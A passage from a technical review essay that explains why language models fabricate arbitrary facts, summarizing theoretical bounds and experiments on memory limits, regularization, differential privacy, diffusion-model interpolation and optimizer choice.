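With a million true statements, a billion unseen ones and d = 1%, the factor is 0.9. There is then a 99% chance that at least 90% of the model's new statements, weighted by probability, are false.

The theorem does not require calibration. False unseen statements far outnumber true ones, so a model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements puts most of it on false ones. Concentrating on a few almost always selects false ones too, because the model cannot distinguish them from true ones. In this setting, a model can avoid fabrication only by producing nothing new. It can still answer "I don't know" without fabricating if that response appears in the training data.

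Das and Srivastava also derive a lower bound by dividing the missing mass by K + 1, where K is the number of true statements. The bound is very weak. With a million true statements and a missing mass of 30%, the minimum fabrication rate it guarantees is at most about one in three million. But it does not depend on the size of the training data, while Kalai and Vempala's bound under the same assumptions becomes uninformative after about U/K documents, or 1,000 in this example.

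The experiments in *Innovation* used n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. When the models trained on a sample of 10,000 biographical records, every new record they generated was false. In a second test, on 2,350 customer reviews, the innovation rate closely tracked the share of outputs that judges rejected. But the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, so this test measured nonsense more than factual error. Like the monofact bound, the theorem covers only arbitrary facts.

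### Which false answer appears

The monofact bound limits how often a model fabricates, but treats all false answers alike. In the supplement's proof, the calibrated model that comes close to the bound guesses evenly among all possible answers to an unseen question, so its false answers are sampled fabrications. DeepSeek-V3 appears to have produced some when Kalai and colleagues asked it three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong.

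Calibration does not explain confident fabrications of arbitrary facts. Suppose a model assigned a 90% probability to one date for each of many unfamiliar people. A calibrated model would be right 90% of the time, but this model would be right about once in 365 times. Such errors need another cause, such as associations between categories or interference from a similar name. They may be common. In the SimpleQA experiment, about a third of the wrong answers from three models and two thirds of those from Claude Opus 4.5 passed the consistency check.

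The two accounts are compatible because they answer different questions. Missing facts explain why a model has to guess, and test scoring may explain why it does not abstain. Implicit regularization could explain how the model divides its probability among possible answers, and therefore why it attributes an invented marketing paper to a marketing journal.

Researchers could compare the accounts by training models with different optimizers on invented biographies while varying the monofact rate. A fabrication rate that rose with the monofact rate and barely depended on the optimizer would favor the statistical account. Implicit regularization would be favored if changing the optimizer, with the data and the abstention rate held fixed, changed which wrong answers the model gave. For instance, given the norms in the shared-feature example, gradient descent should extend a majority answer to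 new people more strongly than Adam when the training data contain an exception.

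## Limited memory for arbitrary facts

In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) use limited memory to explain why a model can be as confident in some false answers as in true ones. Missing training data can explain why a model guesses, but not this confidence. In the paper's setting, the training data contain every true fact and the model can reject any claim it does not recognize. It still accepts some false claims because it has too few bits to distinguish all of them from the facts. The theory of exact fits instead assumes that a model has capacity to spare.

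### Bloom filters and false acceptances

Guo and Li treat factual knowledge as membership testing. In their setup, only a few claims are true out of a large set of plausible ones, such as every combination of an author, a title and a journal. The model receives one claim and scores how likely it is to be true, from 0 to 1. The true claims are a random subset, so no pattern helps to find them. Every claim outside the training data counts as false.

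A standard tool for this kind of task is the Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom proposed in 1970. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. Hash functions map each item's text to seemingly random positions in the row. To store an item, the filter sets the bits at its positions to 1. To check an item, the filter accepts it if all the bits at its positions are 1.

Suppose a Bloom filter stores "Ana, May 3" by setting bits 2 and 7, and "Ben, June 9" by setting bits 4 and 7. If "Carl, July 1" maps to bits 2 and 4, the filter accepts that claim too, although nobody stored it. A Bloom filter never rejects an item it has stored, so all its errors are false acceptances. Allowing these errors saves memory. The filter needs only about 9.6 bits per item to keep false acceptances at 1%, however long the items are.

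A counting argument shows how little memory any such method could use. With B bits, a memory can be in 2^B different states. Suppose each state accepts a fraction q of all plausible claims. A particular state then accepts all of n randomly chosen facts with a probability of about qⁿ. For at least one state to suit a typical set of facts, 2^B · qⁿ must be about 1 or more, so

bits per fact = B/n ≥ log₂(1/q)

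For 1% false acceptances, the minimum is 6.6 bits. With 10 bits per fact, q is 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves it.

Suppose there are 100 facts and a million plausible false claims. With 10 bits per fact, the best memory that recognizes every fact also accepts about 977 false claims, so more than 90% of what it accepts is false. Storing the list of facts without errors would take about 15 bits per fact, or about 35 if there were a trillion false claims.

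### The cost of separating facts from false claims

The full theorem also covers graded scores and models that fail to recognize some facts. Let P be the distribution of scores on facts and Q the distribution of scores on false claims. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different they are:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(s) · log₂(P(s)/Q(s)), summed over all scores s

The KL divergence between the score distributions for facts and false claims is zero if the two are the same, and large if facts often get scores that false claims rarely get. Guo and Li prove that the minimum memory per fact is the smallest KL divergence among all pairs of distributions that keep the errors within chosen limits. This holds in the limit where there are many facts but they make up a vanishing share of the plausible claims. If every fact scores 0.9 and so does one false claim in 1,024, the KL divergence is log₂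 1,024, or 10 bits, as in the counting argument.

They then measure errors with the log-loss, which is −ln s for a fact with score s and −ln(1 − s) for a false claim. Only one pair of score distributions is optimal under this loss. Every fact gets the same high score, a fraction q of false claims gets that score too, and all other false claims get 0. This requires log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact.

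No false claim gets a score in between, because a score that no fact receives would identify the claim as false, and the model could lower its loss by changing that score to 0. So the only false claims with a positive score are those that the memory can't distinguish from facts.

A confidence threshold therefore cannot remove the errors without also removing the facts. If the shared score is 0.9, a threshold below 0.9 accepts the 100 facts along with the 977 false claims, and a threshold above 0.9 rejects them all.

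The formula also gives the extra memory required for abstention. A memory with 8.5 bits per person can return the right birthday for everyone in the training data, but it has no room to record who those people are, so it also returns a date for any other name. Rejecting all but one in 1,024 unfamiliar names takes another 10 bits per person, more than the birthday itself.

### Forgetting facts to avoid false claims

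The log-loss punishes forgetting severely, since a fact with a score of 0 has an infinite loss. A model with a different goal could forget some facts on purpose. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, give a lower bound for this case. If a model accepts a share α of the facts and its scores carry at most R bits of information per fact, then in the same limit

false acceptance rate ≥ 2^(−(R + H(α))/α)

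Here H(α) = −α log₂ α − (1 − α) log₂(1 − α), which is never more than 1 bit. The table shows the bound for R = 10.

| Facts the model accepts | Minimum rate of false acceptances | Per million false claims |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,024 | 977 |
| 90% | 1 in 3,200 | 315 |
| 70% | 1 in 48,000 | 21 |
| 50% | 1 in 4.2 million | 0.2 |

Guo and Li derive the same trade-off for models that only accept or reject claims, and they construct a filter that comes arbitrarily close to it. So with the same 10 bits per fact, a system that gave up half its facts could avoid almost all false claims. Fabrication is therefore the best use of limited memory for a model that minimizes log-loss, but not for one whose developers would rather it forget facts than make false claims. Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know" also encourage fabrication, as log-loss does.

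The model would have to be trained for this trade-off from the start. The log-loss solution gives all facts the same score, so raising the threshold afterward cannot drop half of them and keep the rest.

### Experiments with random strings and ISBNs

The theorem describes the best possible use of memory, which training might not find. Guo and Li tested this by training three small transformers from scratch to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Every batch contained all of these strings and an equal number of new random ones labeled as false. The transformers had between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters, so they were short of memory.

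Most false strings scored near 0, but some scored as high as the real ones, as the theorem predicts. The KL divergence between the two sets of scores was about 12% above the minimum for the losses the models reached. The shapes matched less closely when training put more weight on rejecting false strings, because both sets of scores then spread out. When training put more weight on recognizing real strings, the models accepted many more false ones and stored less information per string.

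Memory was extremely limited in these experiments. In a variant where 0.3% of all possible strings were real, a transformer's scores carried 1.81 bits per string, compared with a minimum of 1.61. At 1.61 bits, even an optimal model gives about a third of false strings the same score as the facts. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about models with 10 or more bits per fact, which would rarely make such errors.

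Guo and Li also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with 2 billion parameters, using LoRA. In some runs the model had to recognize 10,000 random 13-digit numbers, and in others 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs it had to reject started with the first four digits of real ones and had a valid check digit. Across 12 runs, the KL divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum, and the model did no better on ISBNs than on random numbers. Pretraining made learning faster but did not noticeably improve the final trade-off.

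In one of the ISBN runs, the scores carried 3.44 bits per ISBN. At that level, a model that recognizes every real ISBN must also accept at least 9% of false ones. The whole model could store far more, but LoRA trained only about 209,000 parameters, and these stored much less per parameter than the small transformers did. The relevant limit is the memory used in training for a particular set of facts, which can be a tiny part of the model's total capacity.

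In both experiments, the model received a complete claim and returned a single number instead of generating text. Its training data also included false claims labeled as false, which ordinary pretraining does not provide. The theorem covers any rule that accepts or rejects claims by the probability a language model gives them, but the experiments do not show that a chatbot's invented references arise this way.

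Guo and Li cite an experiment on generated text in which Pan and colleagues trained models on 400,000 invented profiles. The largest model, with about 253 million parameters, was right only about 40% of the time about people who appeared four times in the training data. For people below a certain frequency, the models wrote grammatical but false profiles. Almost any model that has to complete a profile would do the same, so this result is consistent with the theory but not a strong test of it.

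The theory also does not explain which false claims a model accepts. It treats them all alike, as if errors were random, like those of a Bloom filter, which depend on chance overlaps between positions. Fabricated references are less random, since they often combine a real journal with prominent authors in the right field. The shortage of memory determines how many false claims a model confuses with facts, but shared categories and interference between similar names could determine which ones.

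### Competition between rules and facts

Random strings contain nothing to learn except the strings themselves, whereas real text also contains rules. Xu and colleagues therefore study a setting in which some facts are arbitrary and others follow from them. If Bob is Alice's father and Carol is Bob's mother, for example, then Carol is Alice's grandmother. They prove that the information a model retains from its training data is the sum of three parts:

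retained information = rules + arbitrary facts + a record of which examples were in the training data

The last part is useless as knowledge. It would include, for example, whether the training text stated who Alice's grandmother was or left it to be inferred.

If the total is limited, bits that a model uses for rules are not available for arbitrary facts. Suppose a model retains at most C bits, at least C_rule of them about rules, and recognizes all n arbitrary facts. If we ignore the record of training examples, which would only make things worse, then

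false acceptance rate ≥ 2^(−(C − C_rule)/n)

With a million bits of memory and 100,000 arbitrary facts, a model that learned no rules would have 10 bits per fact and could accept as few as one in 1,024 false claims. If the rules take 300,000 bits, only 7 bits per fact remain and the minimum rises to one in 128. A model can therefore learn the rules perfectly, do as well on new examples as on its training data, and still accept false claims about arbitrary facts. Looking facts up in an external source avoids this limit.

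Xu and colleagues tested this competition by training transformers on invented family-like relations, each written as three tokens: an entity, a relation and another entity. The training data always included all the arbitrary facts (24,704 in the main experiments), while the share of training examples that followed from a rule varied from 25% to 95%. They then replaced the last entity in each arbitrary fact with a wrong one. They counted a false acceptance if the model gave the wrong entity at least as high a probability as it gave the last entity of the lowest-scoring true fact.

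Small and medium-sized models generally had the fewest false acceptances when the training data mixed the two kinds of fact in intermediate proportions. Larger models were less sensitive to the mixture and could reach zero false acceptances. In another experiment, when the number of rules rose from 16 to 6,400 and the number of training examples stayed the same, models of the same size accepted more false claims about arbitrary facts.

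These results fit the theory, but they could have another cause. The lowest-scoring true fact sets the threshold, and that fact can be one that follows from a rule. If a model learns 6,400 rules poorly, the threshold drops and the model accepts more false claims, even if its memory of the arbitrary facts has not changed. The experiments also did not measure how much information the models stored about rules or facts. As in Guo and Li's experiments, the models scored claims they were given, although these transformers did learn by predicting the next token.

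### Fabrication as unwanted generalization

Xu and colleagues suggest viewing fabrication about random facts as "unwanted generalization". A model generalizes well if its loss on new examples is about the same as on its training examples. It is then hard to tell from its losses which examples were in the training data. That is desirable for facts that follow a rule, such as sums.

For arbitrary facts in this setting, the only evidence that a claim is true is that it appeared in the training data. If a model's scores do not separate claims it saw in training from those it did not, it cannot reject false claims, and the confidence it learned for real facts carries over to claims it never saw. This resembles the third premise of the implicit-regularization argument, that a simple fit extends what was learned to new cases, but here the new cases need not be similar to the old ones.

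### Whether a preference for simplicity shrinks the memory for facts

In an appendix, Guo and Li propose a more direct link to implicit regularization. Several theories of generalization guarantee that a model's loss on new data will be close to its training loss if its parameters contain little information about the particular training set. Guo and Li argue that common features of training, such as small random batches, early stopping, weight decay and dropout, limit this information. Training would then discard information about the data whenever doing so barely raised the loss. Rare arbitrary facts would be lost first, because each has little effect on the average loss and no rule can compress it.

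If this is right, a preference for simple solutions causes fabrication by reducing the memory available for facts. Reducing that memory from 10 bits per fact to 8 would quadruple the minimum rate of false acceptances at full recall. Stronger regularization would then make fabrication worse, unless the model also learned to reject more claims.

Guo and Li suggest this link but do not demonstrate it, and they introduce its main step with "If this line of reasoning is correct". Their experiments did not vary the strength of regularization. The generalization theories they cite show that storing little information is enough for a model to generalize well, but they do not show that training produces such a model. Weight decay and dropout are explicit forms of regularization, so evidence about them would not establish the effect of an implicit preference.

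Every exact fit to the training data stores all the training facts, so the link also cannot come from a preference for some exact fits over others. A preference for simplicity can leave facts out only if training stops short of an exact fit, as it probably does for most pretraining text. The proposal therefore gives simplicity a possible role only in a case that the theory of exact fits does not cover.

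The same appendix gives a rival explanation for the small budget, that grammar and other frequent patterns take up most of the memory first. The experiments in which larger models learned more of the rare tasks support this explanation, so a small memory for facts is not evidence of implicit regularization on its own.

The closest test of the proposed link concerns explicit penalties. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyzes data in which most yes-or-no labels follow a linear rule and the rest are random. A model has to apply the rule to new inputs and recall the random labels, which represent facts. In a linear model, a stronger penalty on the squared weights steadily worsens recall of the facts, while accuracy on the rule is best at an intermediate strength. Choosing the best penalty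 for the rule therefore reduces recall of the facts, as one would expect from Guo and Li's argument.

Farné and colleagues prove that a model trained on squared error with almost no penalty can avoid this sacrifice if it has enough spare capacity and a suitable balance between linear and nonlinear features. Such a model recalls every fact and learns the rule as well as it could with any penalty.

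An experiment with 6,144 images, 1,228 of them with random labels, gave a similar result. A four-layer network was trained without a penalty, and then only its last step was refitted with penalties of different strengths. The version that best told cats from dogs in new images still reproduced every random label. A two-layer network at its best setting failed to reproduce some of them.

The results support the idea that regularization can displace facts when a model has too little capacity or its learned features suit the task poorly. But the penalty in this work is explicit, so the results do not show that the implicit preference in language-model training has this effect. A wrong label is also different from a false claim that a model accepts with confidence.

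## Whether changing the strength of regularization helps

If training's bias toward simple solutions causes fabrication, strengthening or weakening it should change how often a model fabricates. Developers cannot set this implicit bias directly, but they can add explicit regularization such as weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero during training. We can use the shared-feature example to predict how weight decay affects stored facts.

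### What weight decay erases first

In that example, the prediction for person i is s + uᵢ, the shared weight plus the person's unique weight. If yᵢ is the correct answer and L is the strength of the weight decay, training minimizes

Σ(s + uᵢ − yᵢ)² + L · (s² + Σuᵢ²)

For a given s, the best unique weight is uᵢ = (yᵢ − s)/(1 + L). Without weight decay, it makes up the whole difference between the shared weight and the person's answer. With L = 1, it makes up only half. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero then gives

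s = (sum of the answers)/(n + 1 + L)

Each person's answer is the average answer over the n people in the training data plus that person's difference from the average. The model's prediction for a person in the training data keeps a fraction (n + 1)/(n + 1 + L) of the average, but only 1/(1 + L) of the difference. With nine people and L = 1, these fractions are 91% and 50%. The model keeps more of the average because all nine examples support it, while only one example supports each difference.

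Shrinking the differences helps when they are noise. If they come from wrong labels, halving them removes three quarters of the squared error they cause. Predictions for new people can also improve, though by less. Suppose the true shared answer is 1 and the noise has a variance of 4. The expected squared error of the shared weight is then 0.37 without weight decay and 0.31 with the best amount of weight decay, L = 3.

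The same shrinkage also erases differences that are facts. Suppose eight people have the answer yes (+1) and one has no (−1). Without weight decay, the model's score for the ninth person is −1. With weight decay of strength L = 1, the score is −0.18. Once L is above 5/3, the score is positive, so the model gives this person the majority's answer even though the correct one was in its training data.

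In the birthday example, the model has one output for each day of the year, and we can read its scores as probabilities. If a person appears k times in a large training set, the model keeps a fraction k/(k + L) of what is specific to that person. The table shows the probability the model gives to the correct birthday.

| Times the person appears | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
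| 1 | 100% | 50% | 9% |
| 10 | 100% | 91% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 91% |

The example therefore predicts that stronger regularization makes a model fabricate more about rare facts from its training data, even when it reduces average error. Farné and colleagues found the same trade-off in their linear model of rules and facts. Weaker regularization should help with rare facts, but no setting helps with people who never appeared in the training data. The example doesn't include the option to abstain, so it describes only models that always answer.

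### Smoothing in image generators

Researchers have varied the strength of regularization directly in diffusion models, the standard type of image generator. Training adds random noise to images and teaches a network to remove it. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. The network in effect learns the score function, the gradient of the log probability of a noisy image. This gradient gives the direction of change that increases the image's probability fastest.

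Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, starts with training data that consist of just two numbers, −1 and 1. When the remaining noise has a small variance t, the exact score at a point x is approximately

(1 − x)/t for positive x, and (−1 − x)/t for negative x

The score always points toward the nearer training example, so a model that followed it exactly would only reproduce its training data. The score also jumps at x = 0. When Chen trained small networks with weight decay to fit this function, the networks replaced the jump with a sloping line, and stronger weight decay spread the line over more of the gap.

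The slope leaves some points between the two examples. If it covers the range from −0.5 to 0.5, for instance, a noisy point at 0.2 ends up at 0.4, while the exact score would move it to 1. Chen also found smoothing in networks trained without explicit regularization, and cites earlier theory that links gradient-based training to an implicit bias toward smooth functions.

Whether 0.4 is a good result depends on the data. It is new and valid if real examples fill the whole line from −1 to 1, but impossible if the only possible values are −1 and 1. Chen regards the effect as a simple form of creativity, while Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, had already identified it as a source of hallucination.

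Mode interpolation means generating samples in the empty space between two clusters of real data. Aithal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3, and drew 100 million samples from it. Some fell between the clusters. These samples became rarer with more training data, and moving the third cluster from 3 to 4 greatly reduced the number between the second and third clusters. With 25 clusters in a square grid, the model interpolated only between nearest neighbors.

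Similar errors appeared in images. In one dataset, each picture contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, but the model sometimes drew the same shape twice. Another model, trained on photos of hands, added extra fingers. Impossible samples tended to fluctuate more than valid ones during the last steps of generation. On the synthetic datasets, a filter based on this difference removed more than 95% of the impossible samples and kept 96% of the valid ones.

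In *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) directly tested how regularization strength affects impossible samples. They trained diffusion models on numbers clustered around 1, 1.5 and 2, and added a penalty on the squared weights. A stronger penalty made the learned score smoother and put more samples between the clusters. Using less training data had the same two effects. Some impossible samples remained even with no penalty, as we would expect if training itself favors smooth functions.

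They also prove a lower bound on how much probability density a model gives to a point at distance d from the real data:

density ≥ C · exp(−S · d − K · d²/2)

Here C is the lowest density at the edge of the real data, S is the largest size of the score, and K is the fastest rate at which the score changes. A smoother score has a smaller K, which raises the lower bound on the density. The bound does not prove that the actual density falls when K grows, so most of the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

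Bhosale and colleagues then reversed the smoothing by penalizing scores that change too slowly, more heavily in the final steps of generation. The table shows the share of generated images that were invalid, such as hands without exactly five fingers or illegal chess positions. Latent diffusion models work on a compressed version of the image.

| Dataset | Standard model | Standard, sharpened | Latent model | Latent, sharpened |
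|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 23.3% | 5.2% | 19.7% | 16.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 4.5% | 3.5% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Playing cards | 22.4% | 2.3% | 17.6% | 7.6% |
| Shapes | 29.5% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 4.7% |
| Chess positions | 71.0% | 56.0% | 11.7% | 9.3% |

Sharpening reduced the invalid share in all ten comparisons, though by very different amounts. The gain on hands is uncertain, because the standard model's invalid share was only 11% in another comparison in the same paper. Making the penalty too strong raised the invalid share again. On chess positions, sharpening also increased the share of boards that were both valid and absent from the training data, so the model did not avoid errors merely by copying training data.

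The score can also be sharpened without retraining. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (Chandran, Anumasa and Liu, 2025) adjusted it during generation. Of 100,000 samples from a one-dimensional model, the number between clusters fell from 250 to 28. On the shapes dataset, invalid images with repeated shapes fell from 6.0% to 2.1%, but blank images rose from 1.3% to 5.3%. The share of good images stayed at 92%, so the adjustment replaced errors with something close to abstention rather than with correct images.

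These results support the idea that smoothing creates false outputs, but they do not test the prediction about arbitrary facts. Every training image follows the rule that a hand has five fingers. Shared patterns like this survive regularization best in the linear example, yet the image models generated hands with the wrong number of fingers. Fabricated references, by contrast, usually follow the rules of a reference but get the particular facts wrong. The experiments that varied weight regularization itself, by Chen and by Bhosale and colleagues, used simple numerical data, while the image experiments changed the smoothness of the score by other means.

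### Private training of language models

The nearest equivalent for language models is differentially private training, which limits the influence of any one example. At each step, it clips the gradient from each example to a maximum length, then adds random noise to the sum. A smaller privacy budget ε means stricter protection. Adding or removing one example can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance for failure. That factor is about 7 for ε = 2 and almost 9 million for ε = 16.

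In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles about AI and 231 about science, all created after GPT-J's training data were collected. They then gave the model a title and had it write the article. An automatic method called FactScore split the text into single claims and calculated the percentage that the real article supported.

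| Training | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuning without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Private training lowered scores by 2.5 to 6.1 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and every difference was statistically significant except the one for ε = 16 on the AI articles. The private models scored close to the model without fine-tuning. The simplest explanation is that they learned few of the new facts but still wrote the articles. Private fine-tuning made no significant difference on articles that GPT-J had already seen in pretraining, so it did not erase old knowledge.

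Human reviewers found the same tendency in a sample of 30 AI articles. Among those where both models scored at least 50, the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's (ε = 16). The reviewers often disagreed with the automatic method about whether the source supported a claim, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

Private pretraining had a larger effect. Google used a privacy budget of 2 throughout the pretraining of VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model. Ramesh and colleagues compared VaultGemma's FactScores with those of four models trained without differential privacy, and added a random sample of older Wikipedia articles to the comparison.

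| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Older articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4 | 50.3 | 28.7 |
| Gemma 2B (first generation) | 49.6 | 51.4 | 29.3 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 43.2 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 27.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 |

On science, VaultGemma did about as well as GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019 that could not have been trained on the articles. The two closest comparisons, both imperfect, are Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mixture of data but is twice as large, and Gemma 3 1B, which is the same size but was trained differently.

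*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), Google's own report on the model, shows more clearly which abilities suffered. VaultGemma correctly answered 11% of the trivia questions in the TriviaQA benchmark, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B. On SIQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday social situations, VaultGemma scored 46% and Gemma 49%. The linear example predicts this pattern, with individual facts disappearing before general patterns. But VaultGemma also scored 39% to Gemma's 61% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text and requires few arbitrary facts. Guessing scores 25% on HellaSwag, so VaultGemma's advantage over chance was less than half of Gemma's.

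Ramesh and colleagues also counted how many of the most likely tokens it took to reach a total probability of 90% in the fine-tuned models. This number rose as the privacy budget became stricter, so the probability was spread over more tokens. The table of birthdays shows the same flattening. When L = 1, the correct date for a person who appears once keeps a probability of 50%, and the other dates share the rest.

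The private models tended to repeat the same false claims, although flatter probabilities should produce sampled fabrications, which change when someone repeats the question. One possible reason is that the models lost individual facts but kept common answers, as when the majority answer replaced the exception in the linear example. Ramesh and colleagues do not test this explanation.

### Why privacy is an indirect test

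Private training reduces memorization, as regularization can, but the noise it adds pushes the weights in random directions and doesn't favor a simple solution, unlike weight decay, which pulls them toward zero. Private training also clips gradients, which is closer to regularization because it limits what a model can learn from one unusual example.

Another experiment by Ramesh and colleagues partly separates the effects of clipping and noise. They taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, over 15 passes through the data, keeping the clipping limit fixed and varying the amount of noise. Without noise, the pretrained model learned even facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass for the model to learn it. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even those it saw 900 times in total. A randomly initialized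 GPT-2 needed more repetitions than the pretrained one.

Clipping was the same throughout, so the noise accounts for these failures. The thresholds are approximate because there were only five facts at each frequency. Noise also increased false statements in a tiny model that predicted each word from the one before, where the researchers added it directly to the word counts without clipping. A regularizer that removed the same amount of individual detail without adding noise might do less damage.

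### Weight decay

A direct test would be to train copies of one language model with different amounts of weight decay and count their fabrications. A limited search found no study that did this in pretraining. Kaplan and colleagues tried weight decay as one remedy for forgetting during fine-tuning, and it protected old facts only slightly and made new ones harder to learn. Controlled studies of false answers usually keep weight decay fixed. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* used none, Guo and Li used 0.01, and Xu and colleagues used 0.1 in their experiments on rules and facts. These studies differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show the effect of weight decay.

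The linear prediction may not apply to ordinary pretraining. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023) found that when a language model is trained on its data only once, weight decay has no regularizing effect and works like a change in the learning rate. The linear example assumes that training continues until the fit and the penalty balance, which may not happen in one pass.

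Weight decay could still erase facts in another way. With AdamW, the usual optimizer, each step multiplies the existing weights by

1 − (learning rate × weight decay)

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, this factor is 0.99997. After 100,000 steps, only about 5% of an early update remains unless later training renews it, which happens often for common facts but may not for rare ones. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) uses this calculation to estimate that, by the end of training, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the examples from the first 40% of its training. For Llama 3 405B, the estimate is the first 10%. The paper calls this analysis heuristic and did not test what either model remembered.

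The evidence about average loss is much better. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters using different amounts of weight decay. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the values that gave the lowest loss on new text were between 0.5 and 1.0, well above the usual 0.1. With 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 did better than 0.3 or 1.0. Stronger weight decay also reduced overfitting and made the models better at learning new tasks afterward, but the study did not measure fabrication.

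Models need more weight decay when they see the same data repeatedly. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the best value was 1.6 for a model with 300 million parameters trained for 16 passes over the data, and 3.2 for one with 1.4 billion parameters trained for 8 passes. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found that strong weight decay is harmful when data are plentiful but becomes useful as data get scarce. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also reports that repeating data calls for more weight decay.

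These findings agree with the linear example's prediction about average error. They also suggest that its prediction about rare facts matters most when a developer trains repeatedly on a small dataset. A developer who does this and chooses the weight decay with the lowest average loss will choose a high value, and the linear example predicts that the model would then lose facts that appear only once in the dataset.

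### Dropout and other penalties

Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of a network at each training step. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) compared models pretrained with dropout rates of 0%, 10% and 30%. The models trained without dropout had lower loss and did better on tests of grammar and reading comprehension. The study did not measure fabricated facts, and the search found no other study that measured them while varying ordinary dropout in pretraining.

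Liu and colleagues also tried to edit facts stored in the models and found that one editing method worked better on models trained without dropout. They suggest that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact. If so, each fact would take up more memory, which under Guo and Li's theory would lead to more false acceptances when memory is short. Nobody in these studies tested whether dropout has this effect.

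In some experiments, though, stronger regularization reduced hallucination. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Adaptively Constraining Information Flow* (2025) reports experiments on fine-tuned models that describe images. For LLaVA, adding dropout to the component that connects the image to the language model lowered one measure of invented objects from 26.7 to 22.7. However, the answer in this task is visible in the picture, so the model does not need to have stored an arbitrary fact. Regularization may simply have made it rely less on which objects often appear together.

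*Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models* (2025) tested a penalty that makes different parts of a model's internal signal less alike. Strengthening the penalty raised the score on a question-answering benchmark for hallucination from 0.320 to 0.404, but made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. This reverses the linear prediction that regularization reduces average error and harms facts. But penalizing similarity differs from penalizing size, so "more regularization" has no single effect on false answers.

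*Hallucination Detox* (2024) reports that dropout aimed at the most variable parts of a model lowered EigenScore, a proxy for hallucination. EigenScore also fell on questions the model answered correctly, so a lower value does not necessarily mean fewer false statements.

### Early stopping and the optimizer

Gekhman and colleagues tested early stopping directly in fine-tuning. It reduced wrong answers about old facts, but the model learned fewer new ones. The biography experiments by Zucchet and colleagues suggest a similar tradeoff in pretraining. A model stopped during the early plateau would have avoided overconfidence about unseen people, but it would have known almost nothing about anyone.

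Changing the optimizer changes the implicit preference itself, so it is the closest test of the original explanation. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. The model learned the people who appeared often almost perfectly with stochastic gradient descent, Adam and Muon. On people who appeared rarely, it did best with Muon and worst with stochastic gradient descent.

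Their analysis of a linear memory explains the difference. Suppose a fifth of the facts make up 80% of the training data, so each common fact appears 16 times as often as each rare one. The first step of gradient descent stores facts in proportion to their frequency, so it stores the common facts 16 times as strongly as the rare ones. Muon gives all directions in its update equal strength, so it stores the rare facts almost as strongly as the common ones. Adam can behave like either, depending on how the model represents the facts.

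The matrices that Muon trained also spread their strength over more patterns than Adam's did, so a weaker tendency toward a few dominant patterns accompanied better recall of rare facts, as the linear prediction would suggest. But the comparison concerns how quickly models learn facts in the training data, and all three optimizers might eventually fit them all. Wang and colleagues measured whether the first token of each answer was correct. They did not ask about people missing from the training data or allow the models to abstain, so the experiment does not show whether Muon changes what a model invents when it has no fact to recall.

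## Whether repetition, model size, architecture or external memory helps

Weight decay, dropout and the optimizer all affect which solution training reaches. Developers can also repeat some facts in the training data, remove other text, build a larger model, give it a separate memory or teach it to abstain. Explanations of fabrication predict different effects for several of these changes, so the results help distinguish between the explanations.

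### What repetition should do

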